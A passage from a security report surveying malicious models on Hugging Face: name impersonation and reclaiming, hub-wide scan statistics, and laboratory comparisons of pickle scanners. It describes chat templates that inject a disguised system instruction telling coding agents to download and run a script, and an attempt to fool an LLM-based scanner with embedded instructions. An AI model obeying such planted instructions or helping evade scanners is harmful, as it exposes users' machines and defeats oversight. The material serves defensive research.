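The second account was called anthfu. HiddenLayer noticed that some of the suspicious accounts followed it, and found six repositories there with another malicious loader.py. All six dated from 24 April 2026, so they had been online for 13 days when HiddenLayer published its first warning on 7 May. HiddenLayer added them to its report in an update on 8 May.

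The script in these repositories did almost the same things as the one in the fake Privacy Filter and fetched its command from the same address. The two files had different hashes, so a hash lookup like the one Hugging Face runs with VirusTotal would not have connected them. A search for the shared address would have, but only after someone had recognised that address as malicious.

The six names included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and versions of Qwen, which are well-known Chinese models. The uploader did not pretend to be their developers. Familiar model names are common under unfamiliar accounts on Hugging Face, because many people legitimately publish converted or modified copies of famous models.

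HiddenLayer does not report downloads or likes for the six repositories, so it is unclear whether they lasted longer because they were less prominent. One campaign is also too little evidence for a general rule. The faked likes did work against the attacker, because they led the researchers from the prominent repository to these six, which they might otherwise have missed.

HiddenLayer also found that the server behind the infostealer had distributed a different program on 26 April. That program was linked to an earlier malicious package on npm, a site for JavaScript software. The firm called the two campaigns "possibly linked". The Hacker News reported that researchers attribute a remote-access program used in the npm campaign to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. The shared server could mean that one group ran both campaigns, or that two groups rented from the same supplier.

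### Company names that anyone could register

Impersonators on Hugging Face could often take a company's exact name, because many companies had never registered theirs. They did not always need a variation such as "Open-OSS" for "OpenAI".

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, an undated report, describes organisations that strangers set up in the names of companies including Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. The firm found them while checking more than 500,000 models with Guardian, probably before Hugging Face adopted that scanner in October 2024. Several of the organisations hosted models with malicious code.

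One of the two examples that Protect AI examined used the name of Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. Its model was a pickle file that sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are settings that programs read from the computer, and developers often store access keys in them. ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, flagged the instruction that ran the code, but Hugging Face's scan showed no warning.

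The other example, the organisation facebook-llama, imitated meta-llama, Meta's real organisation for its Llama models. One of its repositories contained three Python files that contacted an outside web service if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Protect AI does not report that these files stole anything, and they could have been a researcher's test. The Alshaya model is harder to explain as a test because it collected environment variables, which can include working keys, although bug bounty hunters sometimes collect them too.

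Adrian Wood, a practitioner, used company names in this way for bounties and for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack it as a test. Wood's *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, published in March 2024, mentions that some of Wood's own payloads appeared in articles about malicious models. It does not identify them, so readers cannot tell which published discoveries were Wood's tests. Wood also believed that many of the malicious uploads on Hugging Face at the time came from bounty hunters and red teams.

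Wood's method could begin without a malicious model. Anyone with any email address could create an organisation under an unused name and invite a company's employees to join. Hugging Face sent the invitation, which looked official. Employees also found the organisation themselves and asked to join. Wood admitted them and let them upload files, and some created public or private repositories there.

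As the owner, Wood could then read and change everything the employees had uploaded. People are much more likely to run malicious code if it is added to a colleague's model than if it comes in a model from a stranger. A scanner would have found nothing wrong at first, because real employees had uploaded genuine models. In slides for a talk at AI Village, a community of security researchers, Wood explains that machine-learning engineers are attractive targets because they often have access to a company's most sensitive data.

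Wood called this the most effective way to get malicious models in front of people, but did not report how many employees joined, how many grew suspicious, or whether Hugging Face detected any of the organisations. The account shows that the method worked on some people, including engineers who went looking for their employer's page, but not how often it would work.

Wood suggested that invitations should show who sent them, and that Hugging Face should ask anyone creating a company's organisation for an email address at that company. Hugging Face now reviews organisations' email domains and gives a "verified" badge to those that pass. It does not appear to require this before an organisation can operate, since KhalidF had already created an organisation when asking, in *Organization email domain pending verification*, why its verification was still pending. Organisation owners can still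 send email invitations in bulk and accept requests to join, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*.

### Names that their owners gave up

Programs usually request a model by a two-part name, the account name followed by the model name. If the owner renames the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The redirect ends if someone else registers the old name. Programs that still use the old name will then fetch whatever the new owner has uploaded, even if no one mistyped or misread the name.

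In 2023, the software security firm Legit Security showed that strangers could take the former names of some renamed Hugging Face accounts. Security Boulevard published the findings that October in *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023). The researchers first renamed an account of their own and confirmed that the old name became available. They then collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of websites, and checked which now redirected elsewhere. They found tens of accounts whose former names were available, and suspected there were many more because the archive is incomplete.

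One of these names was sberbank-ai, which the owner had changed to ai-forever. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, and Legit Security was able to register the old name. Hugging Face replied that it already retired the old names of the most popular models automatically, which The Information also reported. The automatic system had evidently missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face then blocked the name manually. Legit Security did not learn whether the company also changed the system.

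Estimates of the possible damage varied widely. Legit Security wrote that the problem could affect tens of thousands of developers, while The Information reported the company's claim that hundreds of thousands of apps relied on the ai-forever models. The second figure is close to the download total, so it may count downloads rather than apps. Since one app can download a model many times, the number of apps at risk could have been much smaller.

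Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that the problem extended to the large cloud companies. In their September report for Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, they found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted account. If the owner deleted the models along with the account, programs that request a model get an error until someone registers the name again, and a developer may notice the failure. If the owner first transferred the models to another account, the redirect keeps those requests working, and a stranger who registers the old name can then replace the model without any interruption.

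Google's cloud service Vertex AI offers a catalogue of models that customers can deploy directly from Hugging Face. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model will run. Saraf and Balassiano found models with this mark whose author names were no longer registered on Hugging Face. They registered one of these names, recreated the model and included a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, but not to the rest of Google's cloud.

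They did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint that ran the model. This could have given an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account. The researchers removed their malicious code after each demonstration. They also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, and thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to names anyone could claim. The two demonstrations prove that this kind of attack would have worked, but not that a criminal had tried it.

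In response to the report, which it received in February 2025, Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. An attacker could still re-register a deleted name before the next scan, so Google would also have to check whether the account had the same owner. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* notes that the researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but reports no change by either. Unit 42 wrote that the risk remained.

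Apps on Hugging Face have a similar weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined 938,602 of them and found hyphens in the names of about 47%. If a website still embeds a deleted app by its web address, a different app with a suitably chosen name can receive that address. The study counted 5,069 deletions in 30 days but found only nine websites that an attacker could have exploited this way.

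### What a program can check

Software can detect some forms of impersonation. Wood suggested comparing new account names with popular ones by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into another. This check would catch "EleuterAI", the account name used in a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, because it is one change away from the real EleutherAI.

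"Open-OSS" is four character changes away from "OpenAI". A rule loose enough to flag it would also flag OpenCSG, a legitimate model hub whose name is only three changes away. Comparing spellings would not help with facebook-llama, which is not a misspelling, or with a company's exact name. Hugging Face could catch more impersonators by comparing documentation. A new account that publishes a near-copy of OpenAI's model card and adds an instruction to run a script deserves human review, whatever its name.

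A program cannot tell why someone chose a name. An organisation named after a retailer might belong to an employee who never asked for permission, a researcher working for a bounty, or a thief. Wood's organisations would have looked the same in all three cases until their owner tampered with a model. The verified badge is meant to let a hub ask for proof of identity instead of judging intentions.

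Protect AI pointed out that visitors can easily overlook that the badge is missing, and that a program downloading a model by name had no way to require a verified publisher. The badge also shows only that an organisation controls an email domain, and many honest developers have no company domain to verify. A hijacked account would presumably keep its badge. Wood expected criminals to turn to such takeovers because a popular model already has users.

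Developers can protect themselves against a change in a repository's ownership by pinning the model, which means giving the loading library the identifier of the only version it should accept. Hugging Face gave this advice in response to Legit Security's report. If a stranger takes over the name, the new repository will not contain the pinned version, so the download will fail and the stranger's code will not run.

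Pinning a model to one version does not help if that version is unsafe. Anyone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter on its first day would have received the same malicious script each time. A pinned model also misses later fixes, and it becomes unavailable if the owner deletes it. Unit 42 therefore recommends that organisations scan important models and keep their own copies, and search their code for model names that a stranger could claim. Those names can appear in default settings, comments and example notebooks, which developers may overlook.

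Hugging Face could remove much of this burden by never giving a deleted or abandoned account name to a new owner. It already does this for some popular names, but the sberbank-ai case showed that popularity is a poor way to decide which names to protect. A model with few downloads may still be part of a hospital's software or a cloud company's catalogue. Retiring every name that had ever hosted a public model would inconvenience a few people who wanted an old name, but the hub could still return a name to its previous owner if they proved their identity.

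## Surveys of whole hubs

Unlike case reports, surveys of a whole hub also count the uploads in which no problem was found. Several teams have published surveys of Hugging Face since 2024. One reported problems in about one repository in 27, and another in about one in 650,000. Much of the difference comes from what each team looked for and which files it opened.

### MalHug in 2024

Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group built a program called MalHug to search Hugging Face for malicious code. It ran for more than three months on Ant Group's copy of the hub (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Models Are Codes*). The researchers excluded uploads with restricted access and analysed 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totalling 179.4 terabytes. Almost a fifth of the model repositories contained no model.

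MalHug first extracted any code that might run on a user's computer. In a dataset, this was the loading script, a Python program that Hugging Face's software at the time ran by default when someone opened the dataset. Only 6,578 datasets (3.73%) had one. For a model stored as a pickle, MalHug listed the file's instructions without executing them and selected those that could import or call a function. It then used Fickling, Trail of Bits' tool for analysing pickles, to translate them into readable Python. In Keras models, it looked for Lambda layers, which can hold code, and translated their contents in the same way.

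The program also checked the function names against a list of risky ones, such as functions that run commands or open network connections. Of the thousands of matches, 91.2% were calls to getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labelled getattr unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues examined what these calls looked up and found no malicious use.

MalHug then used taint analysis, which follows data through a program from where it enters to where it ends up. For example, a script that sends the user's environment variables to a website is probably stealing them, although reading the variables or contacting a website may be harmless on its own. Some warning signs, such as shell commands and disguised code, are hard to follow this way, so MalHug searched for them with text-matching rules. Finally, experienced researchers read the suspicious code and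 decided whether it was an attack or a proof of concept.

The survey found 91 malicious models (76 pickle and 15 Keras) and nine malicious loading scripts. They were uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024, so the oldest had probably been online for more than two years. One script stole saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent out a list of the programs running on the user's computer.

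Fewer than 100 attackers were behind these 100 uploads. Ten of the models came from star23, the account whose reverse shells JFrog had also examined, and connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The total also seems to include some researchers' demonstrations, because Zhao and colleagues used "proof-of-concept" as one of the categories for the models they found.

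Unlike JFrog's shares, their figures allow a comparison between formats. About 363,000 models used some form of pickle, and roughly two in 10,000 of these were malicious. Of about 17,700 Keras models, 15 were malicious, or roughly eight in 10,000. A Keras model was therefore about four times as likely to be malicious, but with so few cases, one busy uploader could account for much of the difference.

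### What other scanners made of the same hub

Zhao and colleagues compared MalHug with five existing scanners by what each could analyse rather than by running all five on the same malicious uploads, so the comparison gives no miss rate for Hugging Face's checks. None of the five read dataset loading scripts, so they would have missed all nine malicious scripts. Three of them, including Hugging Face's own scan, read only pickles and would have missed the 15 Keras models.

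The 76 malicious pickles may have been easier to find. Apart from getattr, the main risky functions on the researchers' list appeared 78 times in pickle files. One file can contain several such calls, so the two groups may not match exactly, but the similar totals suggest that functions such as exec, which runs text as Python code, rarely have a legitimate use in a model. A simple list of function names could probably have caught most of these files, provided that its users didn't overlook them among thousands of harmless getattr warnings.

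Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, from early 2024, compares scanners more directly. The firm ran ModelScan, its free scanner, on more than 400,000 Hugging Face models and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them (40%) as unsafe. Protect AI attributed most of these misses to the limits of the hub's scan, which covered only pickles at the time. In a few other cases, the hub missed functions it should have recognised.

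ModelScan counted what a model was able to do, not what it did, so the 40% is not a miss rate for malware. Protect AI's examples include a small language model whose developer it does not accuse of an attack. At least one of the missed models was probably a researcher's test, since its name contained "evil_test". Protect AI also used the article to introduce Guardian, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the gap. The comparison still shows that Hugging Face's scan had a large gap in 2024, and the Keras models MalHug found show that some uploaders were using it.

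### Names that resemble popular ones

A team that included some of MalHug's developers later searched Hugging Face for typosquatting, the practice of publishing under a name that resembles a known one so that users mistake the upload for the original. They presented the study at the Internetware conference in June 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the 100 trending ones. They also examined 127,011 organisations.

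The comparison produced 1,574 suspect models, and 10.4% of them, or about 164, showed suspicious and harmful characteristics. The rest only had suspicious names, which is unsurprising because legitimate copies of famous models often keep most of the original name. A similar name is a reason to inspect an upload, but it is weak evidence that the uploader meant harm.

There were also 625 suspect datasets and 302 suspect organisations. In a sample of the datasets, 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation, while 4.8% of the organisations showed explicit malicious intent. The second percentage probably comes from a sample too, because no whole number out of 302 rounds to 4.8%. These shares don't show that datasets are more dangerous, because impersonation and malicious intent are different standards. Someone can imitate a popular dataset to attract downloads without putting anything harmful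 in it.

Comparing models with the 100 most downloaded ones works best for detecting imitations of established models. New releases also attract impersonators, because people are searching for them and may not yet know the developer's official page. The fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer reported imitated a model released the month before. A survey using this comparison would have missed it unless the genuine model was already in the top 100.

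### What Protect AI counts as an issue

The largest counts come from Protect AI's scanning for Hugging Face. By 1 April 2025, its scanner, Guardian, had covered 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. It had therefore flagged about 3.7% of the repositories, with an average of almost seven issues per flagged model.

Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can make a harmful program look innocent. Its count of issues can therefore include models whose developers added a harmless custom component. This policy suits a bank deciding which models to allow on its servers, which loses little by rejecting a harmless model, but the count is a poor measure of how many people are using the hub to attack others.

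Besides code that runs when a model loads, the category covers archives that can write files to unexpected places when unpacked. It also covers architectural backdoors, which are changes to a model's structure that make it give manipulated answers to certain inputs. Protect AI added detection of several such problems between October 2024 and April 2025. Each addition can raise the count even if nobody has uploaded anything new.

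Protect AI publishes its findings in a database called Insights DB. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database sorts models into safe, unsafe and suspicious, and users can dispute a finding. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 16,977 flagged models from it in January 2026. That is a third of the total reported nine months earlier, although the hub had grown since. The number of attackers is unlikely to have fallen that much, but the later list may have left out the merely suspicious models, Protect AI may have changed its rules, or owners may have deleted or converted many of the files.

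One flagged model is a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. The database lists it because its pickle file could run code during loading. Nguyen and colleagues call such models vulnerable and do not report that this one harmed anyone. A survey that counted it as a malicious upload would also count its downloads as exposures to an attack that may never have existed.

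### The malspark scan in 2026

The most recent survey, the malspark scan that Düzgün reported, took place on 26 November 2026. It covered the most repositories, had the fewest hits, and found the five malicious GGUF models mentioned earlier.

Only 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories contained GGUF models, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). Their weights totalled 2.56 petabytes, about 14 times the data MalHug had processed. To avoid downloading all of it, malspark requested only the beginning and end of each file. It analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual check of the suspicious models then excluded security tests and research samples, leaving the five.

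This method makes it practical for an independent researcher to survey the whole hub, whereas MalHug needed a company's servers and a complete copy of the files. However, the scan reads only the two ends of each file, so it cannot detect anything hidden in the middle. Düzgün showed in a laboratory that data can be hidden there, among the weights.

#### The two models with a hidden program

On 22 and 24 November, an account called Mir2k uploaded the two models that carried a Windows program. The program came after the last block of weights in each file. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of each block, and the software that runs the model reads only those positions, so it ignored the program and the model answered normally.

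The chat templates were still genuine at that point. Mir2k did not add the instruction to print the start command until 26 November, when it replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. A person or scanner that examined only the template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong. A user who tried the model then and recommended it would have been recommending a version that was replaced two days later.

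Hugging Face scans a repository again after each change, so the delay does not fully explain why it missed the models. The altered templates were inside the model files, so replacing the templates should have triggered a new scan. Yet according to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert about the final files.

File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, and many language models are larger. One of the two hidden programs was also compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. GGUF files contain no pickle data for a pickle scanner to check, and the altered template contained instructions to the model in ordinary language. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large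 Scale Validation* reports that test files with altered templates had also passed every automated scan on the hub.

A simpler check could have found both models on the first day. The table at the start of a GGUF file shows where the weights should end, so a scanner can check whether the file continues past that point. The safetensors loader already rejects files with leftover data. Hugging Face could apply the same rule to GGUF uploads without recognising the malware or waiting for the template to change. Some harmless files may also have leftover data, but their owners could rebuild them without altering the weights.

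#### The three models aimed at coding agents

A second account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates added an order, disguised as a system instruction, to download and run a script. Someone who tested the model with other questions would have seen nothing unusual. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

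The three copies together had 482 downloads, about a quarter as many as the Mir2k models had. Even with a coding agent connected, the attack worked only if the model followed the false instruction, and such a small model may often not have done so.

#### Downloads and removal

The five models had 1,502 downloads when malspark scanned them and 2,428 a day later. Almost all of the new downloads were of the two Mir2k models, so several hundred people or programs may have downloaded a copy with a working trigger. Faisal reports that the total was 2,807 on 28 November. Some of the later downloads probably came from researchers who had read about the malware.

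Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, but on 29 November KIberblick found that the copy of the timdedid model on Ollama was still available, with 173 downloads. The file's hash matched the one Düzgün had published, so Ollama could have identified the file without analysing it. Hubs could block such copies automatically if they shared the hashes of files they had removed, but this would not affect copies already on users' computers.

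KIberblick's check also supports part of Düzgün's account. Local Model Watch had labelled the findings unverified because it had no confirmation from Hugging Face. The later removal and the matching hash make it much more likely that the models were malicious, but they don't show that the scan found every malicious model on the hub.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that were expected but not yet released, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have intended to fill them as soon as the real models came out. The empty repositories are not among the five hits because they contained no malware, so the survey would have missed the account if it had held only these.

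### Other surveys of chat templates

*Canary*, an undated, self-published survey of about 185,000 GGUF models, counted 24 malicious templates. That rate is much higher than malspark's, but *Canary* used a broader definition. It looked for any template that secretly changes what a model says, including by suppressing information or answering differently when the user types certain words. All five models that malspark found were meant to run a program or script on the user's computer. *Canary* covered fewer models than malspark, which suggests that it ran earlier, so some of the 24 may have disappeared by November.

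A narrower survey could miss all of these templates. Ecosyste.ms' *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) describes a search for public models that might exploit a newly discovered flaw in how llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, processed templates. The templates that malspark found didn't need this flaw, because they contained only ordinary instructions for adding text to a conversation.

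### Why the hit rates differ

Dividing each survey's hits by the number of uploads scanned gives the following rates.

| Survey | Uploads scanned | What counted as a hit | Hits | Hits per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | About 3,700 |
| Protect AI, early 2024 | More than 400,000 models | Function able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | About 840 |
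| Internetware study, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | Name resembling a popular model's | 1,574 | 154 |
| Internetware study, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | Suspicious name and harmful characteristics | About 164 | 16 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious code, after manual review | 91 | 13 |
| *Canary*, undated | About 185,000 GGUF models | Template that secretly changes answers | 24 | 13 |
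| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 176,386 datasets | Malicious loading script, after manual review | 9 | 5 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | Malicious model, excluding tests | 5 | 2.2 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | All 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF model, excluding tests | 5 | 0.15 |

The highest rate is about 24,000 times the lowest. Differing definitions can contribute a lot to this gap, as the two surveys from 2024 show. Zhao and colleagues and Protect AI searched the same hub for dangerous code in pickle and Keras files, within months of each other. But Protect AI's rate was about 65 times higher, mainly because it counted models that could run code, while Zhao and colleagues counted only models whose code they judged malicious.

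The range of formats a survey covers also has a large effect, and can make a hub look safer than it is. More than 3 million of the repositories in the malspark survey contained no GGUF model, so the survey would have found nothing in them even if every one had held a malicious pickle. Leaving them out raises the rate from 0.15 to 2.2 per 100,000. The same adjustment matters for MalHug's datasets, most of which had no loading script. Among those that did, about one in 730 was malicious.

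Neither MalHug nor malspark covered ordinary Python scripts in model repositories. Such scripts carried the malware in the fake OpenAI repository and in the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories from 2026. Neither survey's results would include malware distributed this way, however much of it was on the hub.

Earlier removals also lower the count. A scan finds only the models online at the time, so its result depends on how long malicious models stay online as well as the number uploaded. For illustration, suppose attackers publish ten malicious models a week and a scanner recognises every one. If each model stays online for a year, a scan will find about 520. If Hugging Face removes each after a week, a scan will find about ten, even though attackers are publishing at the same rate.

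Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories that ThreatRoundup linked to the AI agent ARTEX two days before the malspark scan, so no survey that began on 26 November would include them, whichever formats it covered. MalHug's finds had accumulated on the hub over more than two years, whereas all five models found in the malspark scan were less than a week old, perhaps because Hugging Face had removed older ones or because the method was new. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template changed later.

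Malicious uploads that nobody recognises have the least certain effect, since none of the counts include them. Comparing two surveys could give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one survey finds 90 malicious models and another finds 60, with 30 in common. The second survey found a third of the first one's models, so if it works equally well on the rest, its 60 finds are about a third of the total. There would then be about 180 malicious models, 60 of which neither survey found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

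Zhao and colleagues published the malicious uploads they found, so other researchers could attempt this comparison for the models online in 2024. The estimate would be reliable only if the two surveys detected malware independently. But most scanners look for similar functions and file formats, so they tend to find the same models and miss the same ones. This would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

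## Laboratory tests of scanners

Unlike surveys, laboratory tests can measure a scanner's false negative rate. They can also measure its false positive rate, the share of harmless files it flags. Both rates depend heavily on which files the researchers choose, and recent tests of the same scanners have produced surprisingly different results.

### How scanners decide

Most of MalHug's false leads came from getattr, which looks up part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues found it in YOLO11, a harmless image-recognition model from Ultralytics. When the file loads, getattr looks up the function that runs one of the model's components. In a malicious file, it could instead look up a function that runs commands on the user's computer.

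A denylist scanner flags any file that uses a function on its list of dangerous functions. ModelScan mainly works this way. If getattr is on the list, the scanner flags YOLO11 along with the malicious file. If it isn't, the scanner passes both, unless the malicious file also uses a function that is on the list.

An allowlist scanner accepts only the functions on its list and flags everything else. Fickling's list contains little beyond a few basic Python types, so it flags getattr and most of the functions that machine-learning libraries use to rebuild a model. PickleScan combines the two kinds of list.

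A scanner that reads context also examines what the file does with the function. In YOLO11, getattr looks up a part of the model, and nothing that follows accesses the user's files or the network. A scanner that can follow these steps has a basis for passing YOLO11 and flagging the malicious file.

Two studies tested ModelScan on the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, reported that it missed nine malicious models and flagged no harmless ones. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also counted nine misses, but ModelScan flagged 16 harmless models because getattr was on its denylist. ModelScan's developers had apparently added getattr between the two tests. If so, lengthening the denylist produced 16 false alarms and no additional detections on these models.

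When a loader enforces an allowlist, the user cannot open a rejected model at all. PickleBall, a restricted loader, blocked all 84 malicious models. It analyses each library's source code to build a separate allowlist for that library, while PyTorch's restricted loader uses one list for everything. As a result, PickleBall rejected 51 harmless models and PyTorch's loader rejected 95.

### DITTO

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a context-reading scanner. They began with the pickle files from their survey of popular repositories, described earlier. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of those files "unsafe" and had no valid scan result for 685.

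The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO that used getattr in the ordinary way. One of the 21, from BoltzGen, had about 600,000 downloads a month. The 685 unlabelled files were also harmless.

Every "unsafe" label in the survey was therefore a false alarm. The survey covered only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so the label may still be correct for some less popular models. Hugging Face would probably have removed a popular model that was malicious, and most malicious uploads never become popular. The team did not check the "safe" files in the same way, so the survey gives no miss rate.

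Qin and colleagues then ran three scanners on these 706 harmless files and nine attack files of their own. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could read, or 25.4%. Fickling flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged 4.2% but failed to read about 30% of the whole set.

#### How DITTO works

DITTO opens a model with the same library that a user would, so it finds the pickle wherever the format has stored it. It takes over just before the pickle's instructions run and carries out the routine ones itself. If the file would fetch, call or change something outside a list of safe functions, DITTO records the step without performing it. It then discards the steps that are unrelated to the recorded ones, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average.

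A language model reads what remains. The default is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is instructed that a harmless file should only load a model's structure and weights. It describes how the file uses each risky function, then labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For one malicious model, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two. In those two steps, the file fetched eval, a function that runs text as Python code, and called it on text the attacker had supplied. A human reviewer could check the verdict in about a minute, whereas PickleScan and ModelScan would only report that the file imports a dangerous function.

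#### Results on the benchmark

For the main test, the team combined its 715 files with the 336 from PickleBall. After correcting one label, it had 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could read, and DITTO's are averages over three runs.

| Scanner | Files read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | Seconds per file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
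| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes seven attack files that it could not read. A user who downloads one of these files is no safer than if the scanner had passed it, and counting all seven as misses raises the rate to 7.6%. The same adjustment roughly doubles ModelScan's miss rate, to about 17%.

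A hub could instead flag every file that its scanner cannot read. With ModelScan, this would flag about 209 more harmless files and raise the false positive rate from 4.9% to about 26%, close to PickleScan's. Treating unreadable files as suspicious is still sensible, but the hub first needs a scanner that can read nearly every file.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, found a similar weakness in a test at the online marketplace eBay. They built 70 malicious and 65 harmless kinds of file. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 kinds (49.6%), though all of those verdicts were correct. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, reached a verdict on all 135. It caught all 70 malicious kinds but wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

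Hugging Face runs several scanners, but combining scanners did not improve on ModelAudit alone in a test by Lan and colleagues. ModelScan and Fickling detected nothing that ModelAudit had missed, and every false alarm remained. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all 48 kinds of malicious file on which ModelScan had failed to finish, but they also flagged nearly every harmless file they judged, so this is weak evidence that they can tell malicious files from harmless ones. All the files were synthetic, so these percentages do not estimate rates on a real hub.

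#### How far to trust DITTO's figures

DITTO's developers also built the benchmark, and their choice of files favours DITTO. Of the 959 harmless models, 706 were ones that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or wrongly labelled "unsafe". PickleScan was bound to do badly on the wrongly labelled files, because they were included on the basis of its own errors. The difference between the two scanners is probably smaller on ordinary uploads.

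The language model also makes mistakes. DITTO raised 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven of them, the model described the file as harmless in its reasoning but classified it as malicious in its verdict. In the other 13, it had too little information and assumed the file was malicious.

Results also varied with the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small, old OpenAI model, DITTO raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of the missed files were obvious demonstrations that performed simple actions such as printing a message. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors and took about a quarter of the time. A hub could therefore improve DITTO by replacing its language model, but would have to test each new model before relying on it.

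An attacker could also put instructions in the file for the language model to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still flagged the file. This single test is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

DITTO reads only pickle files, so it would not have examined the Python script in the fake OpenAI repository or the altered chat templates that malspark found. Looking for altered weights requires different methods.

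### Running the model to see what it does

Ali and Case's program, ModelShield, checks models by running their code. It loads a model in an isolated process, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. It flags only sequences of requests that match one of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a file of saved passwords and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

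On the PickleBall files, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless models but detected only 47 of the 84 labelled malicious. The 37 misses included one harmless file mislabelled as malicious, an error Qin and colleagues also noticed. Another 23 ran without doing any harm, and 16 of those only printed text. Of the remaining 13, nine failed to run properly because they needed Windows or a missing Python package. ModelShield missed 44% of the files labelled malicious, but only 13 of 60 (22%) if the mislabelled file and the 23 harmless ones are excluded.

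The two teams' results for Fickling show how widely such tests can differ. Ali and Case reported that it detected two of the 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues, whose benchmark contained 83 of the same files, reported that it missed about 1%. Ali and Case found that Fickling could not open PyTorch's archive format, so Qin and colleagues may have used a newer version or prepared the files differently. It is therefore worth repeating the test on a few of one's own files before choosing a scanner from published error rates.

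#### A test on real uploads

Between 25 March and 5 May 2026, ModelShield also scanned newly uploaded models, including 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One was the fake Qwen2 model described earlier, so halaali198, who reported it, was evidently Hala Ali, a Virginia Commonwealth University researcher using an automated scanner, and not simply an alert user.

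When Ali and Case ran four other scanners on the 41 models, ModelScan detected 12 (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). PickleScan's low detection rate is the most worrying, because the files were real uploads to the hub that relies on it. Most of the files were probably demonstrations, since Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware.

The comparison also favors ModelShield, because the 41 models are the ones it found. To look for others, Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alert by hand. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. Eight of these were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them.

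Ali and Case kept the program running until 19 August, scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. The program detected one piece of real malware within an hour of upload, but by then the model already had 126 downloads. Few users are likely to react that quickly.

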